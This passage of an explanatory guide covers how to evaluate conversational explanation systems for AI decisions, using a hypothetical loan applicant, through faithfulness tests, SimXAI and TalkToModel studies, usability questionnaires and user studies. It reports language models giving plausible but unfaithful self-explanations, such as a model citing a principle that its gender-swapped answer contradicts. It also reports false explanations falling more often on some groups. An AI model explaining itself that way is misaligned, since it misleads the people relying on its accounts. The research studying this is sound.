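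Importance and direction are worth scoring separately because a method can get one right and the other wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes an experiment that used SHAP to score 116 features inside a language model, then altered those features directly to measure their real effects. SHAP's importance scores had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the measured effects, but its directions had no significant correlation with them. A loan assistant with this defect could tell Anna that her debts mattered, but not whether they had helped or hurt her. SHAP may not fail this way for Anna, since a table of loan applications is very different from the inside of a language model, but the result is a reason to test direction.

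Another check is stability, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (Pinto and Paquette, 2024) calls stability a prerequisite for faithfulness. That seems too strong, because if the loan model has a sharp threshold, two nearly identical applicants on either side of it should get different explanations. Stability is also not enough, because a method that attributed every refusal to income would be perfectly stable whether or not the model used income.

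Repeating the explanation for the same case is a fairer test. *Shapley in Context* (2026) does this for a language model's judgments of financial risk, and measures how far each factor's rank in a single run differs from its rank when the runs are averaged. The ranks were very stable when the factors' average scores were far apart, and changed slightly when the scores were close. If Anna's income and debts swapped ranks between runs, the assistant should tell her that they mattered about equally.

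### Why a convincing explanation may be false

None of these tests depends on whether Anna finds the explanation convincing. Pinto and Paquette call an explanation plausible if it agrees with human intuition. When Anna finds low income a believable reason for a refusal, she is comparing the explanation with her own ideas about how banks lend. She would find it just as believable if the model had ignored her income and refused her because of her age, so her judgment doesn't show which reason the model used.

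A faithful explanation can also be implausible, like the one that showed a classifier of religious posts relying on the word "Posting". Pinto and Paquette say that such a case is evidence of a problem with the model, but they also say that an explanation must be plausible to be understood. These claims are hard to reconcile, because an engineer has to understand the implausible explanation to find the problem.

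Language models make the problem worse because they are good at producing plausible text. Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller (2022) warn in *Mediators* that models that generate explanations usually learn from a few reasons people have found acceptable, which may lead users to trust them too much.

### Testing the conversational layer

*SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a conversational layer and a set of tests for such layers. The system, SimXAI, uses a single, relatively small language model (8 billion parameters) that can call 11 functions. One returns a prediction, and the other ten answer the types of question that Liao and colleagues collected from designers. If a question leaves out an argument, the language model looks for it in the earlier dialogue or asks the user.

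| What the test measures | Dataset | Size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function selection for single questions | CoXQL and Compass | 462 questions | 86% |
| Function selection in short dialogues | Compass-MultiTurn | 26 questions in 10 dialogues | 88% |
| Function selection in long dialogues | SYN-Sentiment | 40 questions in 4 dialogues | 92.5% |
| Function selection in long dialogues | SYN-HeartRate | 31 questions in 4 dialogues | 96% |
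| Response-to-tool faithfulness | SYN-QA-Sentiment | 71 question-answer pairs across this and the next dataset | 93.6% |
| Response-to-tool faithfulness | SYN-QA-HeartRate | See above | 91.5% |
| Coherent use of earlier dialogue | SYN-Sentiment | Only questions that depend on earlier turns | 90.9% |
| Coherent use of earlier dialogue | SYN-HeartRate | Only questions that depend on earlier turns | 94.7% |

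The researchers made the short dialogues, which have four to six turns, by joining related questions from Compass and replacing repeated text with words such as "it". GPT-5.1 wrote the long dialogues, which have 12 to 24 turns. Five members of the research group gave these an average of 3.75 out of 5 for realism. To test response-to-tool faithfulness, the researchers wrote the correct function output by hand for each question and judged whether it fully supported the reply. A language model acting as judge agreed with the human verdicts about 90% of the time.

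The function-selection scores measure only whether SimXAI chose the right function, not whether it used the right arguments, so they are less reassuring than they look. If Anna asked about earning £15,000 more and the assistant set her income to £15,000, that would still count as a success because it chose the what-if function. A bank should score the whole function call, including whether the assistant correctly treats each number as an increase or a new value.

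SimXAI scored higher in longer dialogues. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the context helped it work out what users meant, which may be true, but the long dialogues also came from a different source. GPT-5.1 wrote the questions in some of them using the list of functions, with instructions to cover every function, so these questions were probably easier to match to a function than real users' questions would be. The datasets are also small. With 31 questions, one more mistake lowers the score by about three percentage points.

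Errors also accumulate across steps. If errors in choosing the function and wording the reply were independent, about 87% of the sentiment questions (0.925 × 0.936) would get both the right function and a supported reply. Counting wrong function arguments as errors would lower that figure.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the most important limit, which is that a reply can accurately report a misleading tool output. If LIME misdescribes the effect of Anna's debts, the assistant can repeat the error and still score 100% for response-to-tool faithfulness. The bank therefore also needs the deletion test.

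### Templates and generated replies

Older systems such as TalkToModel answer with prewritten templates, which leave little room for distortion. Nguyen and colleagues therefore rate three such systems highly for response faithfulness, but they based the ratings on the systems' design and did not measure faithfulness.

Template systems handle follow-up questions less well. In one conversation with TalkToModel, a user asked what the model would predict if a patient's glucose was 50, and then, "What if it was 105?" The system left glucose at 50, set the patient's body mass index to 105 and predicted diabetes. When SimXAI replaced the conversational layer, the system changed glucose to 105 and predicted no diabetes. XAgent, another template system, told a user that the model would refuse a loan. When the user asked why, it replied that it wasn't sure it had understood.

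Nguyen and colleagues looked for cases where the older systems had failed, so these examples don't show how often such failures happen. They suggest that TalkToModel's kind of failure is more dangerous, since XAgent's user at least knew that something had gone wrong. But TalkToModel's reply restated the inputs it had used, so an attentive user could have noticed the impossible body mass index. An assistant that uses a language model could restate its inputs too. In a study with 30 participants, people answered more questions correctly with SimXAI than with the original TalkToModel.

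When a language model writes the reply, evaluators can partly automate the check for distortion. In *How good is my story?* (2024), a second language model reads a generated account of a SHAP result and extracts each feature's rank and sign (whether the feature raised or lowered the score), which the evaluator compares with the SHAP table. To test this method, the researchers shuffled the SHAP values among the features before generating the text, and the check caught an error in every resulting account. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) also checks each feature's actual value and sends any errors back for correction.

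For Anna, this check would catch a false claim that her years in the job had counted against her. It could easily miss the unsupported advice that a longer credit history would help, because advice has no rank, sign or value to compare. So evaluators also need to search the reply for claims that have no counterpart in the tool output.

Evaluators should also check which groups the errors affect. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain SHAP results for 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education. The models made plausible but false statements in response to certain feature values. Some social groups had these values more often, so they received more false statements. A bank could therefore report high average faithfulness even if one group of applicants got much less accurate explanations.

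Asking people to rate the accuracy of answers is a poor substitute for these checks. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) took 20 questions from real conversations about credit and diabetes predictions. Nine experts and 11 laypeople compared the original template answers with answers generated by a language model, rating each from 1 to 5. All of them could see the underlying explanation and were told to treat any added information as incorrect.

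| Rating | Experts: template | Experts: generated | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factual correctness, SHAP answers only | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Both groups found the generated answers more plausible and useful, but the experts thought they were less accurate. The gap was largest for SHAP. The original system had flipped the axis of its SHAP chart to make it easier to read, and the language model sometimes got the direction wrong despite instructions. Laypeople still preferred the generated SHAP answers overall.

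The accuracy ratings are weak evidence because the raters agreed barely more than chance would produce. Feustel and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. For factual correctness, it was 0.02 among experts and 0.04 among laypeople, even though the researchers used only the three raters in each group who agreed most. An evaluator should check matters of fact, such as whether a reply has reversed the sign of a SHAP value, against the table instead.

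### When a language model explains its own decision

So far, the assistant has used a language model only to talk about a separate loan model. A bank could instead have a language model assess Anna's application and explain its reasons. The evaluator would have no tool output to compare with the reply, so response-to-tool faithfulness would not apply. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that such self-explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection.

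One way to check is to apply an explanation method to the language model and compare the results with the model's answers. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut et al., 2025) had four small open models predict whether borrowers would repay their loans. It also asked each model whether each feature would have a positive, negative or neutral impact, and compared the answers with SHAP values for that model's predictions. Depending on the model and the prompt, the answers agreed with SHAP on 3 to 8 of the 12 numerical features, compared with about 4 expected from guessing.

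AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models relied on associations with feature names such as "profit" or "liabilities". If so, the models' answers were plausible but not faithful. However, the researchers asked about each feature in general, so the experiment doesn't directly test explanations of individual decisions.

Another option is to ask the language model for a counterfactual and then run the model on it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models this way on three datasets. In one dataset, the models used age and education to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each dataset contained every combination of inputs, so the researchers could find the smallest change that would have flipped each prediction.

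When the researchers asked for any change that would flip an income prediction, the models' suggestions worked 97% of the time on average, but the changes were often much larger than necessary. When asked what would lift a predicted price above $1.5 million in the house-price dataset, OpenAI's o3 suggested the largest house possible in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the success rate for income predictions fell to 36%. In Anna's case, a model asked for any change might say she needed to earn £500,000, which would work but is too far above the real threshold to help her. Asked for the smallest change, it might say £31,000, which would not be enough.

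Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The test is still useful because it is easy to run and gives a clear answer. But it only covers explanations that propose a specific change, and many self-explanations just give reasons.

### Counterfactual simulatability

Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to changed inputs. The reader can be a person or another language model. Suppose a language model rejects Anna's application with the explanation that her income is too low for her debts. An evaluator prepares ten altered versions of the application, such as one with half the debts, and records the model's decision on each. A reader who has seen only the original application and the refusal predicts six of the ten decisions correctly, and eight after also seeing the explanation.

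Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible, and call the result normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Anna's explanation, the score is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5, so the explanation removed half of the reader's errors. A score of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it misled the reader.

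Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of original and changed cases, covering health, business and ethics. They took the changed cases from real datasets and allowed at most two features to differ, which avoids impossible cases. Five other language models acted as readers, and the explanations from all 18 models helped them, with gains of 11% to 37%. This is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about how a model behaves.

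However, Anna can't tell from an average gain whether her own explanation is one of the good ones. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five readers made the wrong prediction after seeing them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

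An explanation may also improve a reader's predictions by teaching them about the task, so a gain in prediction doesn't prove that the model has special knowledge of itself. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The self-explanations were better by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and the other models' explanations provided roughly 90% of the benefit.

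In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage. They trained one model to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same data. The second model predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. The two papers test different abilities, since Mayne and colleagues used ordinary written explanations and Karvonen and colleagues used trained yes-or-no predictions. Even on the more favourable result, a model's self-knowledge adds little, so a bank has no strong reason to trust an explanation more because it came from the model that made the decision.

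Karvonen and colleagues also show how to investigate a self-explanation by changing the input. Gemma 3 gave the wrong range of outputs for code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 runs, so the original names had evidently caused the error. The researchers then trained models to write explanations of this kind. On new cases, the explanations helped weaker readers but misled stronger ones, because the explanations were specific and confident but often wrong.

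Results depend heavily on which altered inputs the evaluator chooses. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested how well 28 people predicted model behavior on seven kinds of altered question. Explanations raised their accuracy by 6 percentage points on one kind and lowered it by 2 on another. Overall, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

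Fluent wording also adds little. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, also by Hong and Roth (2026), a language model acted as the reader and predicted other models' answers to questions about a passage. A plain template that quoted the most influential sentence raised its accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points. When a language model rewrote the selected evidence as fluent prose, the gain was only about 2 points. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised accuracy the most, by 18 to 24 points. But one model's reasoning also helped the reader predict other models' answers quite well, so much of it was probably about the passage rather than that model.

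Simulatability is harder to measure when the output is free text. As *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out, a reader may correctly infer that a summary will mention an event without being able to predict its wording. Measurement is also harder because a model's answers to the same input can vary randomly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimates that even a reader who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer could reach an NSG of only 78%. Evaluators should therefore run each changed input several times before blaming the explanation for a wrong prediction.

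For a decision like Anna's, it would be reasonable to treat a self-explanation as a hypothesis about which factors mattered. But before the assistant tells her that £45,000 would have been enough, it should run the language model on her application with that income, several times if the model's answers vary. The bank could then check the reply against a tool output, as it would any other what-if answer.

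## What do usability scores and user ratings tell you?

Even if the bank has confirmed that its assistant's answers are true of the model, Anna may find the assistant slow or confusing and give up before she gets the answer she needs. The easiest way to find out is to ask her, and evaluations of conversational explanations rely heavily on questionnaires. Ratings are good evidence of how people experienced a system, but much weaker evidence of whether they got correct answers from it. In some experiments, people preferred the explanations that helped them less.

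### What the questionnaires measure

With most questionnaires, participants use the system and then rate statements about it, and the researcher combines the ratings into a score. The table lists some of the most common questionnaires.

| Questionnaire | What participants rate | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | Whether an explanation is understandable, satisfying, complete, detailed enough and useful for their goals | Ratings of agreement, combined into one score |
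| System Usability Scale (SUS) | Ten statements about matters such as complexity, ease of learning and confidence | 0 to 100 |
| BUS-11 | Eleven statements about a chatbot, covering clarity, memory for context, accuracy, privacy and speed | 1 to 5 for each statement |
| NASA Task Load Index | Mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance | 0 to 100 for each, then a plain or weighted average |
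| User Engagement Scale (short form) | Twelve statements about absorption, usability, appearance and reward | 1 to 5, averaged after reversing the negative statements |
| Trust in Automation scale | Twelve statements, seven about trust and five about suspicion | 1 to 7, often averaged after reversing the five about suspicion |

The SUS has the least obvious scoring. Its ten statements alternate between praise and criticism, and participants rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. The researcher subtracts 1 from each rating of praise, subtracts each rating of criticism from 5, adds up the results and multiplies the total by 2.5. If Anna rates all the praise 4 and all the criticism 2, every statement contributes 3 points and her score is 75. If she gives every statement a 4 without reading it, her score is 50. A score of 75 doesn't mean that 75% of users completed their tasks.

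Trust scores need the most careful interpretation, because the questionnaire doesn't measure whether people follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is the only one of the six that is specific to explanations. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system, so the scale measures perceived understanding. They drafted nine statements and asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers whether each was essential, useful or unnecessary. Many were confused by the statement about whether the explanation contained irrelevant details. It was the only statement where agreement counted against the explanation, and Hoffman's team recalculated the results without it.

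Hoffman and colleagues then had eight volunteers use the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. The team concluded that the scale is valid, but the evidence is thin. The difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p < 0.08), and the bad explanations were sparse, with irrelevant details and some false statements. A bank would more often need to tell apart two fluent explanations, one of which is wrong about the model.

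### Why a consistent scale can measure the wrong thing

Researchers often support a questionnaire by reporting its Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to its statements go together:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − S/T)

Here k is the number of statements, S is the sum of the variances of the individual statements, and T is the variance of participants' total scores. If people who rate one statement highly also tend to rate the others highly, T is much larger than S and alpha approaches 1. If the answers are unrelated, T equals S and alpha is 0.

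Suppose a scale has four statements, each with a variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The sum of the variances, S, is 4 and the variance of the total score, T, is 10, so alpha is 0.80, which researchers usually consider good. Adding four more statements of the same kind raises alpha to 0.89, although the correlations are still 0.5. A long questionnaire can therefore have a high alpha partly because it is long.

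Alpha also can't show what the statements measure. Suppose the bank asks applicants whether the assistant's replies were clear, sensible, convincing and easy to follow, and calls the average "understanding of the model". A fluent but false reply could score highly on all four. Alpha would be high too, because the statements consistently measure fluency instead of understanding.

Nguyen and colleagues used BUS-11 to compare the original TalkToModel with a version that had SimXAI as its conversational layer. Ratings were more consistent for the original (alpha = 0.925) than for the SimXAI version (alpha = 0.856), even though people gave more wrong answers with the original. BUS-11 covers matters as different as privacy and waiting time, so such high values may partly reflect a general liking or dislike that influenced every rating.

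### Measures from the conversation

A questionnaire records what people remember and think afterwards. The conversation log records what happened, and evaluators can get several measures from it:

- **Turns or time per correct answer** is the total number of turns, or the total time, divided by the number of questions that participants answered correctly.
- **Rephrased questions** are attempts to ask the same thing again in different words, usually because the first reply didn't help.
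- **Failed replies** are error messages, refusals and replies with no meaningful answer.
- **Unanswered question types** are kinds of question, such as "what if" or "why not", that users ask but the system can't handle.

To interpret any of these measures, the evaluator has to know what the user was trying to do. If Anna asks one question and leaves, she may have got what she wanted or given up. If she has a long conversation, the assistant may have confused her or she may have become interested. Dividing the number of turns by the number of correct answers solves part of this problem, because a user who gives up quickly adds a few turns but no correct answers.

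Failed replies are the easiest to count, but the count leaves out cases where the system misread a question and still answered fluently. An evaluator therefore also has to check a sample of apparently successful replies against the questions, including some from users who never complained.

### The SimXAI and TalkToModel studies

Nguyen and colleagues used questionnaires and logs. They recruited 30 people without relevant expertise through Prolific, an online research platform. Each person used both versions of TalkToModel, in random order. Both versions had the same prediction model, data and explanation methods. With each version, participants answered nine multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, some of which required a follow-up question.

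| Measure | Original TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Accuracy, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Average turns | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Average chat time | 7.4 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Turns per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |
| BUS-11: communication was clear | 3.33 | 4.60 |
| BUS-11: kept track of context | 3.13 | 4.37 |
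| BUS-11: helped me achieve my goal | 3.10 | 4.37 |
| BUS-11: responses were accurate | 3.63 | 4.47 |
| BUS-11: easy to find information | 4.13 | 4.50 |
| BUS-11: short waiting time | 4.37 | 4.03 |

It is fairer to count "unable to answer" as wrong when measuring accuracy, since a user who can't find an answer hasn't succeeded. With that scoring, the improvement is about 31 percentage points instead of 33, so the conclusion is the same.

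Turns per correct answer roughly halved, from about 2.7 with the original to 1.3 with SimXAI, mostly because participants gave more correct answers. Correct answers rose from 138 to 227, while total turns fell from about 372 to 300. With correct answers still at 138, the shorter conversations would have reduced the ratio only to 2.17. An evaluator who reports this ratio should therefore also report total turns and the number of correct answers.

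Most of the ratings favored the same system as the accuracy results, and 24 of the 30 participants preferred SimXAI. The ratings also helped locate the problem, because context was one of the original's weak points and SimXAI was meant to handle it better. But the size of the ratings is misleading. Participants gave the original 4.13 out of 5 for how easy it was to find information, even though about two in five of their answers were wrong when they used it.

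Users rated the original slightly better on waiting time, but the difference wasn't significant. This is compatible with the shorter chat time, because people can find their answers sooner even if each reply takes longer. A bank deciding whether to pay for faster replies would set different priorities depending on which of the two measures it used.

Nguyen and colleagues list rephrased questions and failed replies among their measures but give no counts of either, so it is unclear how often conversations broke down. The study's questions were also mostly about retrieving facts, such as a patient's recorded value for a feature or the most important feature for a prediction. High accuracy shows that people could get correct information from the assistant, but a test of understanding is needed to show whether they could then predict the model's behaviour without it.

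The original TalkToModel had done much better in its developers' study. Slack and colleagues asked 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning to answer five questions with TalkToModel and five with a dashboard. Participants could also choose "could not determine". The last row of the table is the product of the first two.

| Measure | Healthcare workers: dashboard | Healthcare workers: TalkToModel | Machine learning group: dashboard | Machine learning group: TalkToModel |
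|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions completed | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Accuracy on completed questions | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Correct answers out of all questions | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

The median time per question was 76.3 seconds with TalkToModel and 158.8 seconds with the dashboard. Among the healthcare workers, 82.2% found TalkToModel easier to use and 73.3% thought they would be more likely to use it in future. Only 53.8% of the machine learning group thought they would be more likely to use it, although they correctly answered every question they completed with it. One participant in this group explained that they would almost always rather look at the data than get an answer within seconds. If Slack and colleagues had measured only intended use, they would have badly underestimated how much TalkToModel helped this group.

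A success rate depends heavily on who chose the questions. Healthcare workers in the TalkToModel study got 79% of all questions right, while Nguyen and colleagues' participants got 53% with the same system. The participants differed, but the questions probably matter more. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included follow-up questions, which TalkToModel handles poorly. Slack and colleagues report that TalkToModel failed to resolve only 6 of more than 1,000 messages. That is hard to reconcile with the later result unless the system misread many messages but still replied fluently, or few of the messages were difficult follow-ups.

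### A comparison of chat and dashboard

Most systems change several things at once, so it is hard to know whether an advantage comes from the chat. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the chat. They gave people with healthcare backgrounds a chat assistant and a dashboard that explained the same heart disease model with the same three methods: SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if queries. They recruited ten participants but excluded five whose questionnaires showed signs of AI assistance or other dishonest participation.

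The remaining five rated each interface from 1 to 5. The median difference was two points in favour of the chat for ease of use, clarity and perceived understanding, but zero for trust and likely future use. The participant with the most clinical experience gave both interfaces the same rating on every measure. In follow-up interviews, three participants all wanted a tool that combined the chat and the dashboard.

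The answers to the task questions are more informative than the ratings. When asked which feature contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five participants answered correctly with the chat. With the dashboard, all five instead named the feature that mattered most across all patients. The dashboard showed both kinds of importance side by side, and two participants said they weren't sure which one the question meant. However, each interface came with different questions about different patients, so some of the difference in answers could come from the questions.

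The chat also caused a mistake that the dashboard didn't. When asked to describe the model, one participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the chat, instead of the decision tree that made the predictions. Someone who thinks a chatbot assessed the patient has no good basis for judging whether the prediction is reliable. Yet every participant, including this one, rated the chat at least as understandable as the dashboard.

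Barbu and colleagues told participants to write that they couldn't tell if they were unable to find an answer with reasonable effort. Two did so when asked to use the dashboard to describe the dataset, and one gave up on its partial dependence plot as "too inconvenient". Abandoned questions are a useful measure because forced guesses would have hidden them. With only five participants, these results are weak evidence about clinicians in general.

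### When people prefer the less helpful explanation

The clearest evidence that ratings can mislead comes from two experiments in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). Participants saw photographs of 24 meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. For half of the meals, participants saw example-based explanations, which showed four other meals that the AI classed as similar. For the other half, they saw lists of the ingredients the AI had recognised, which could include mistakes such as avocado where the photograph showed apple.

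In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. This was a proxy task because people who use a nutrition app don't need to predict its output. In the decision experiment, participants judged the fat content themselves. Sixty-five saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no AI.

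| Measure | Example-based explanations | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction experiment: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Prediction experiment: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Prediction experiment: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Decision experiment: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision experiment: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Decision experiment: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
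| Decision experiment: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's output preferred the examples, while people who made their own decisions preferred the ingredient lists. A designer who relied on the prediction experiment would have chosen the explanation that the people making decisions liked less.

Even within the decision experiment, people trusted and preferred the ingredient lists but were 15 percentage points worse at overruling the AI's mistakes with them than with examples. Overall accuracy hardly showed this difference. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, as in the prediction experiment, the figures in the table imply that people were right about 74% of the time with examples and 73% with ingredient lists. Evaluators therefore need to report accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

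Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is mental effort. Participants in the prediction experiment had to study the explanations and preferred the kind that took less work. People making their own decisions could skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. They may have done this more often with ingredient lists, which were harder to use but perhaps made the AI seem more competent. The experiments didn't test this directly, but an additional study is consistent with it. When 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which forced them to pay attention, eight preferred the examples.

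The ratings correctly showed that some explanation was better than none. People who saw explanations trusted the AI more than those who saw only its recommendations, found it more helpful, and were more accurate (74% correct against 68%). But the ratings favored the explanation that was worse at exposing mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

Ratings can also fail to show that an explanation has no useful content. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught people two chess tactics with practice puzzles and then tested them on new ones. One group got useful explanations, such as that a move uses a pawn to attack the king and rook at once. A second group got placebic explanations, such as that the move was the most advantageous, which they already knew because the computer had recommended it. A third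 group got only the recommended moves.

The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so someone who needed three moves and 20 seconds would score 0.129. The group with useful explanations averaged 0.129 on the test, significantly higher than the placebic group's 0.102. The group without explanations averaged 0.110. Yet the groups didn't differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or the computer assistant, or in how well they thought the assistant had explained its moves. The average rating for how well it had explained them was slightly lower in the group with useful explanations.

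Shymanski and colleagues had expected any explanation to be more satisfying than none, but this didn't happen. They suspect that people were annoyed because the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared. The results don't prove that useful and placebic explanations are equally satisfying, since a study with groups of about 30 could easily miss a moderate difference. They do support including a placebic control, because satisfaction ratings alone would have given the researchers no reason to choose the explanations that taught people something.

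A third study, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), compared six formats for the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, using 50 participants. The formats included plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a breakdown into smaller problems. The researchers chose 27 arithmetic, factual and logic problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six formats. They then planted a single error in some of the reasoning, so they knew what participants should find.

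Participants preferred the plans and breakdowns, but they detected and located errors better with plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also caused more false alarms, where people see an error in correct reasoning. Lim and colleagues found that people trusted these formats highly and were not very willing to check them. Pipeline Mag's *The AI Plan You Approve Is the One You Check Least* (2026), an AI-generated trade article about the study, reports false alarm rates of 19.2% for plans, 20.8% for breakdowns and 7.7% for plain reasoning.

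The preference for plans was mild. According to Pipeline Mag, 26% of participants ranked plans first. An even split among the six formats would have given plans about 17%. The participants were also checking fixed texts about puzzles, which is quite different from asking an assistant about a loan. But the false alarms would still matter to the bank, because a loan officer who sees errors in sound reasoning wastes time on good decisions and might overrule some of them.

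### Why ratings are still worth collecting

The best argument for ratings is that an explanation can't help people who refuse to use it. Suppose loan officers make 70% of their decisions correctly without help. One assistant raises this to 85%, but the officers find it so tiresome that only 20% keep using it. Another raises it to 80%, and 60% keep using it. Across all officers, the first assistant gives 73% correct decisions and the second 76%. The first would wrongly look better in a laboratory study where everyone has to use the assistant.

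Too little trust can have the same effect. *Explanations as Dialogues* warns that explanations that don't suit users can make them distrust the system and eventually abandon it. If the bank's loan officers ignore an accurate assistant because they dislike its tone, the bank has a problem that no faithfulness test would detect.

This argument supports measuring use more than measuring satisfaction. Ratings are relevant because they may predict use, but they don't always predict it well. Where possible, the bank should count how many officers still open the assistant after a month, and use ratings to find out why the others stopped. Before launch, the bank has no usage to count, so ratings may be the best evidence available.

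For some purposes, such as getting people to watch more films, acceptance is part of the goal. Frustration and mental effort also matter in themselves, since a refused applicant who gets the right answer after an exhausting conversation has had a worse experience than one who gets it easily. Asking people is the most direct way to measure both.

Comments can also reveal problems that researchers didn't think to test. In Barbu and colleagues' study, a participant who worked in primary care in Estonia pointed out that general practitioners there don't have access to one of the model's inputs, a problem that an accuracy score wouldn't have shown. The participant also said that these doctors record cholesterol in different units from those on the screen.

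The timing of ratings also matters. *Explanations as Dialogues* points out that an explanation has a different effect after a frustrating exchange than it does on its own. If the bank asks people to rate single replies out of context, it learns little about a conversation in which Anna has already asked the same question twice. It could instead ask for a short rating after each task and match the ratings to the log to see which replies came before a drop in ratings.

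### What evaluations of dialogue systems have left out

By February 2023, researchers had published at least 15 studies or designs of dialogue-based explanation systems. Those that included an evaluation relied mainly on questionnaires and on exploring how people used the system. Only one, by Sklar and Azhar, gave participants an objective task. People played a treasure-hunt game with a robot, and the study tested whether they did better when the robot could explain its choices. There was no significant improvement, and fewer than a third of the participants asked for an explanation. In other studies, people reported more trust and a favourable view of the explanations, but without an objective task there was no way to tell whether they had benefited.

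The systems also covered few types of question. Twelve answered "why" questions, but only one answered questions about the model's performance, and none answered questions about how to get a different result as a separate category. Satisfaction ratings can easily fail to reveal these gaps if participants ask only the questions the system suggests. The situation has improved with TalkToModel and SimXAI, which cover many more types of question and have both been tested objectively.

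Few of the systems had a stated goal for the dialogue, and none checked whether the user had reached one. Conversations often ended when the user lost interest. An evaluator can fix this by defining an end point in advance. For Anna, the end point could be naming a change that would get her the loan. The evaluator can then count how many conversations reach that point and separate the users who finished from those who gave up.

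None of the systems could challenge a false premise in a question. Suppose Anna asks, "Why did my postcode count against me?" The bank's model doesn't use postcodes, so the assistant should tell her that. If it instead gives a plausible account of how location affects risk, she may be satisfied and base a complaint on it. She has no reason to give the reply a low rating, because she already believed the premise.

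Evaluators can test whether an assistant corrects false premises by writing questions that contain them and counting the corrections. Barbu and colleagues ran a similar test on six language models, using 15 requests that conflicted with the earlier conversation. The correct response was to question the request without calling any function. The best model, a version of Gemma 4, did this for 13 of the 15 requests. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which ran the chat in their user study, did it for only 2. Participants still rated that chat as clearer and easier to use than the dashboard.

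## How do you test whether users understand the model?

People who find an assistant clear and easy to use may still be unable to predict what the model would do with the next loan application, so an evaluator has to test their understanding. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that participants learned from the assistant. They may have looked up the answers in it or already had good instincts about who gets loans.

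### Predicting the model and knowing how it works

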